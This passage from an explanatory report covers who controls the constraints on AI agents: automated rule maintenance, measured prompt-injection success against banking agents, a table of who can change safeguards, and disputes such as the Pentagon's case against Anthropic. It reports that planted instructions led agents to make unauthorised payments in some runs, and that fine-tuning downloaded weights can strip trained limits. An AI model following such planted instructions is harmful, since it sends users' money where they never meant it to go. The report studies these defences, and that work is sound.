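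*ActGov* (2026) automates part of the maintenance. A language model proposes rule changes based on tool descriptions, records of harmless tasks and past attacks that got through. The harmless tasks help it find rules that are too strict, and the attacks help it find missing ones. The system adopts a new rule set only after a solver proves that the rules preserve security properties fixed in advance.

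Replacing the model affects fixed rules less than other constraints. Yu and colleagues switched the agent from a Gemma model to a Llama model and kept the same three banking rules. Attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time against Gemma and 44.1% against Llama without the rules, and never succeeded against either model with them.

However, the rules allowed payments to anyone the user had paid before, and planted instructions sometimes led the agent to make such a payment. This happened in 2.8% of attack runs with Gemma and, under the same rules, in 7.9% with the new model, Llama. A company can therefore keep its rules when it changes models, but it should measure again what they let through.

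### Who can change or remove a constraint

| Who | Can change or remove | Usually cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a hosted model | The weights, its own classifiers, and access to the model | The deploying company's permission rules and sandbox |
| Deploying company | The system prompt, permission rules, sandbox and its own monitors | The weights and the developer's classifiers |
| User | Approvals, and settings that administrators leave open | Settings that administrators lock |
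| Government | Who may use a model, through orders to the developer | A company's rules, unless the law lets it order a change |
| Anyone holding the weights | Trained limits, and any classifier supplied with the model | Rules and sandboxes on other people's systems |

A developer can change a hosted model's constraints without its customers noticing. Anthropic planned to do this with a hidden safeguard that made Fable 5 less useful for building competing models. After complaints, it decided within a day of the launch to make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff," and warned that users might get more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

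Customers can ask for looser limits, but the developer decides who gets them. Anthropic runs one programme for vetted cybersecurity workers and another for life scientists. The US government helped develop the second, which gives biologists access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research.

Control over reviewing how a model was used is moving towards the deploying company. At launch, Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Under a new arrangement for businesses, the data will stay in the customer's cloud storage, and by default the customer's staff will do any human review. This keeps a company's mail more private, but if the company is misusing the model, its own staff will be reviewing the evidence.

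The government could order Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5, but only Anthropic could repair the classifier. In June, OpenAI limited early access to GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases but wants a law that sets out a transparent procedure based on technical facts.

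The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about whether a developer's control over its model is a danger. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A judge in San Francisco found a separate designation unlawful in August, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld this one 2–1, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The same ability lets a developer repair a faulty safeguard, so a customer cannot easily remove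 the risk and keep the benefit. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

Customers who download a model's weights no longer depend on the developer in this way, but they get its fixes only if they install them. They can remove the trained limits by fine-tuning, and a directive like the one in June could not retrieve the copies. But a departing employee who runs such a model on a laptop still has to get the client list from the company's file server, which checks the employee's credentials regardless of what the model would refuse.
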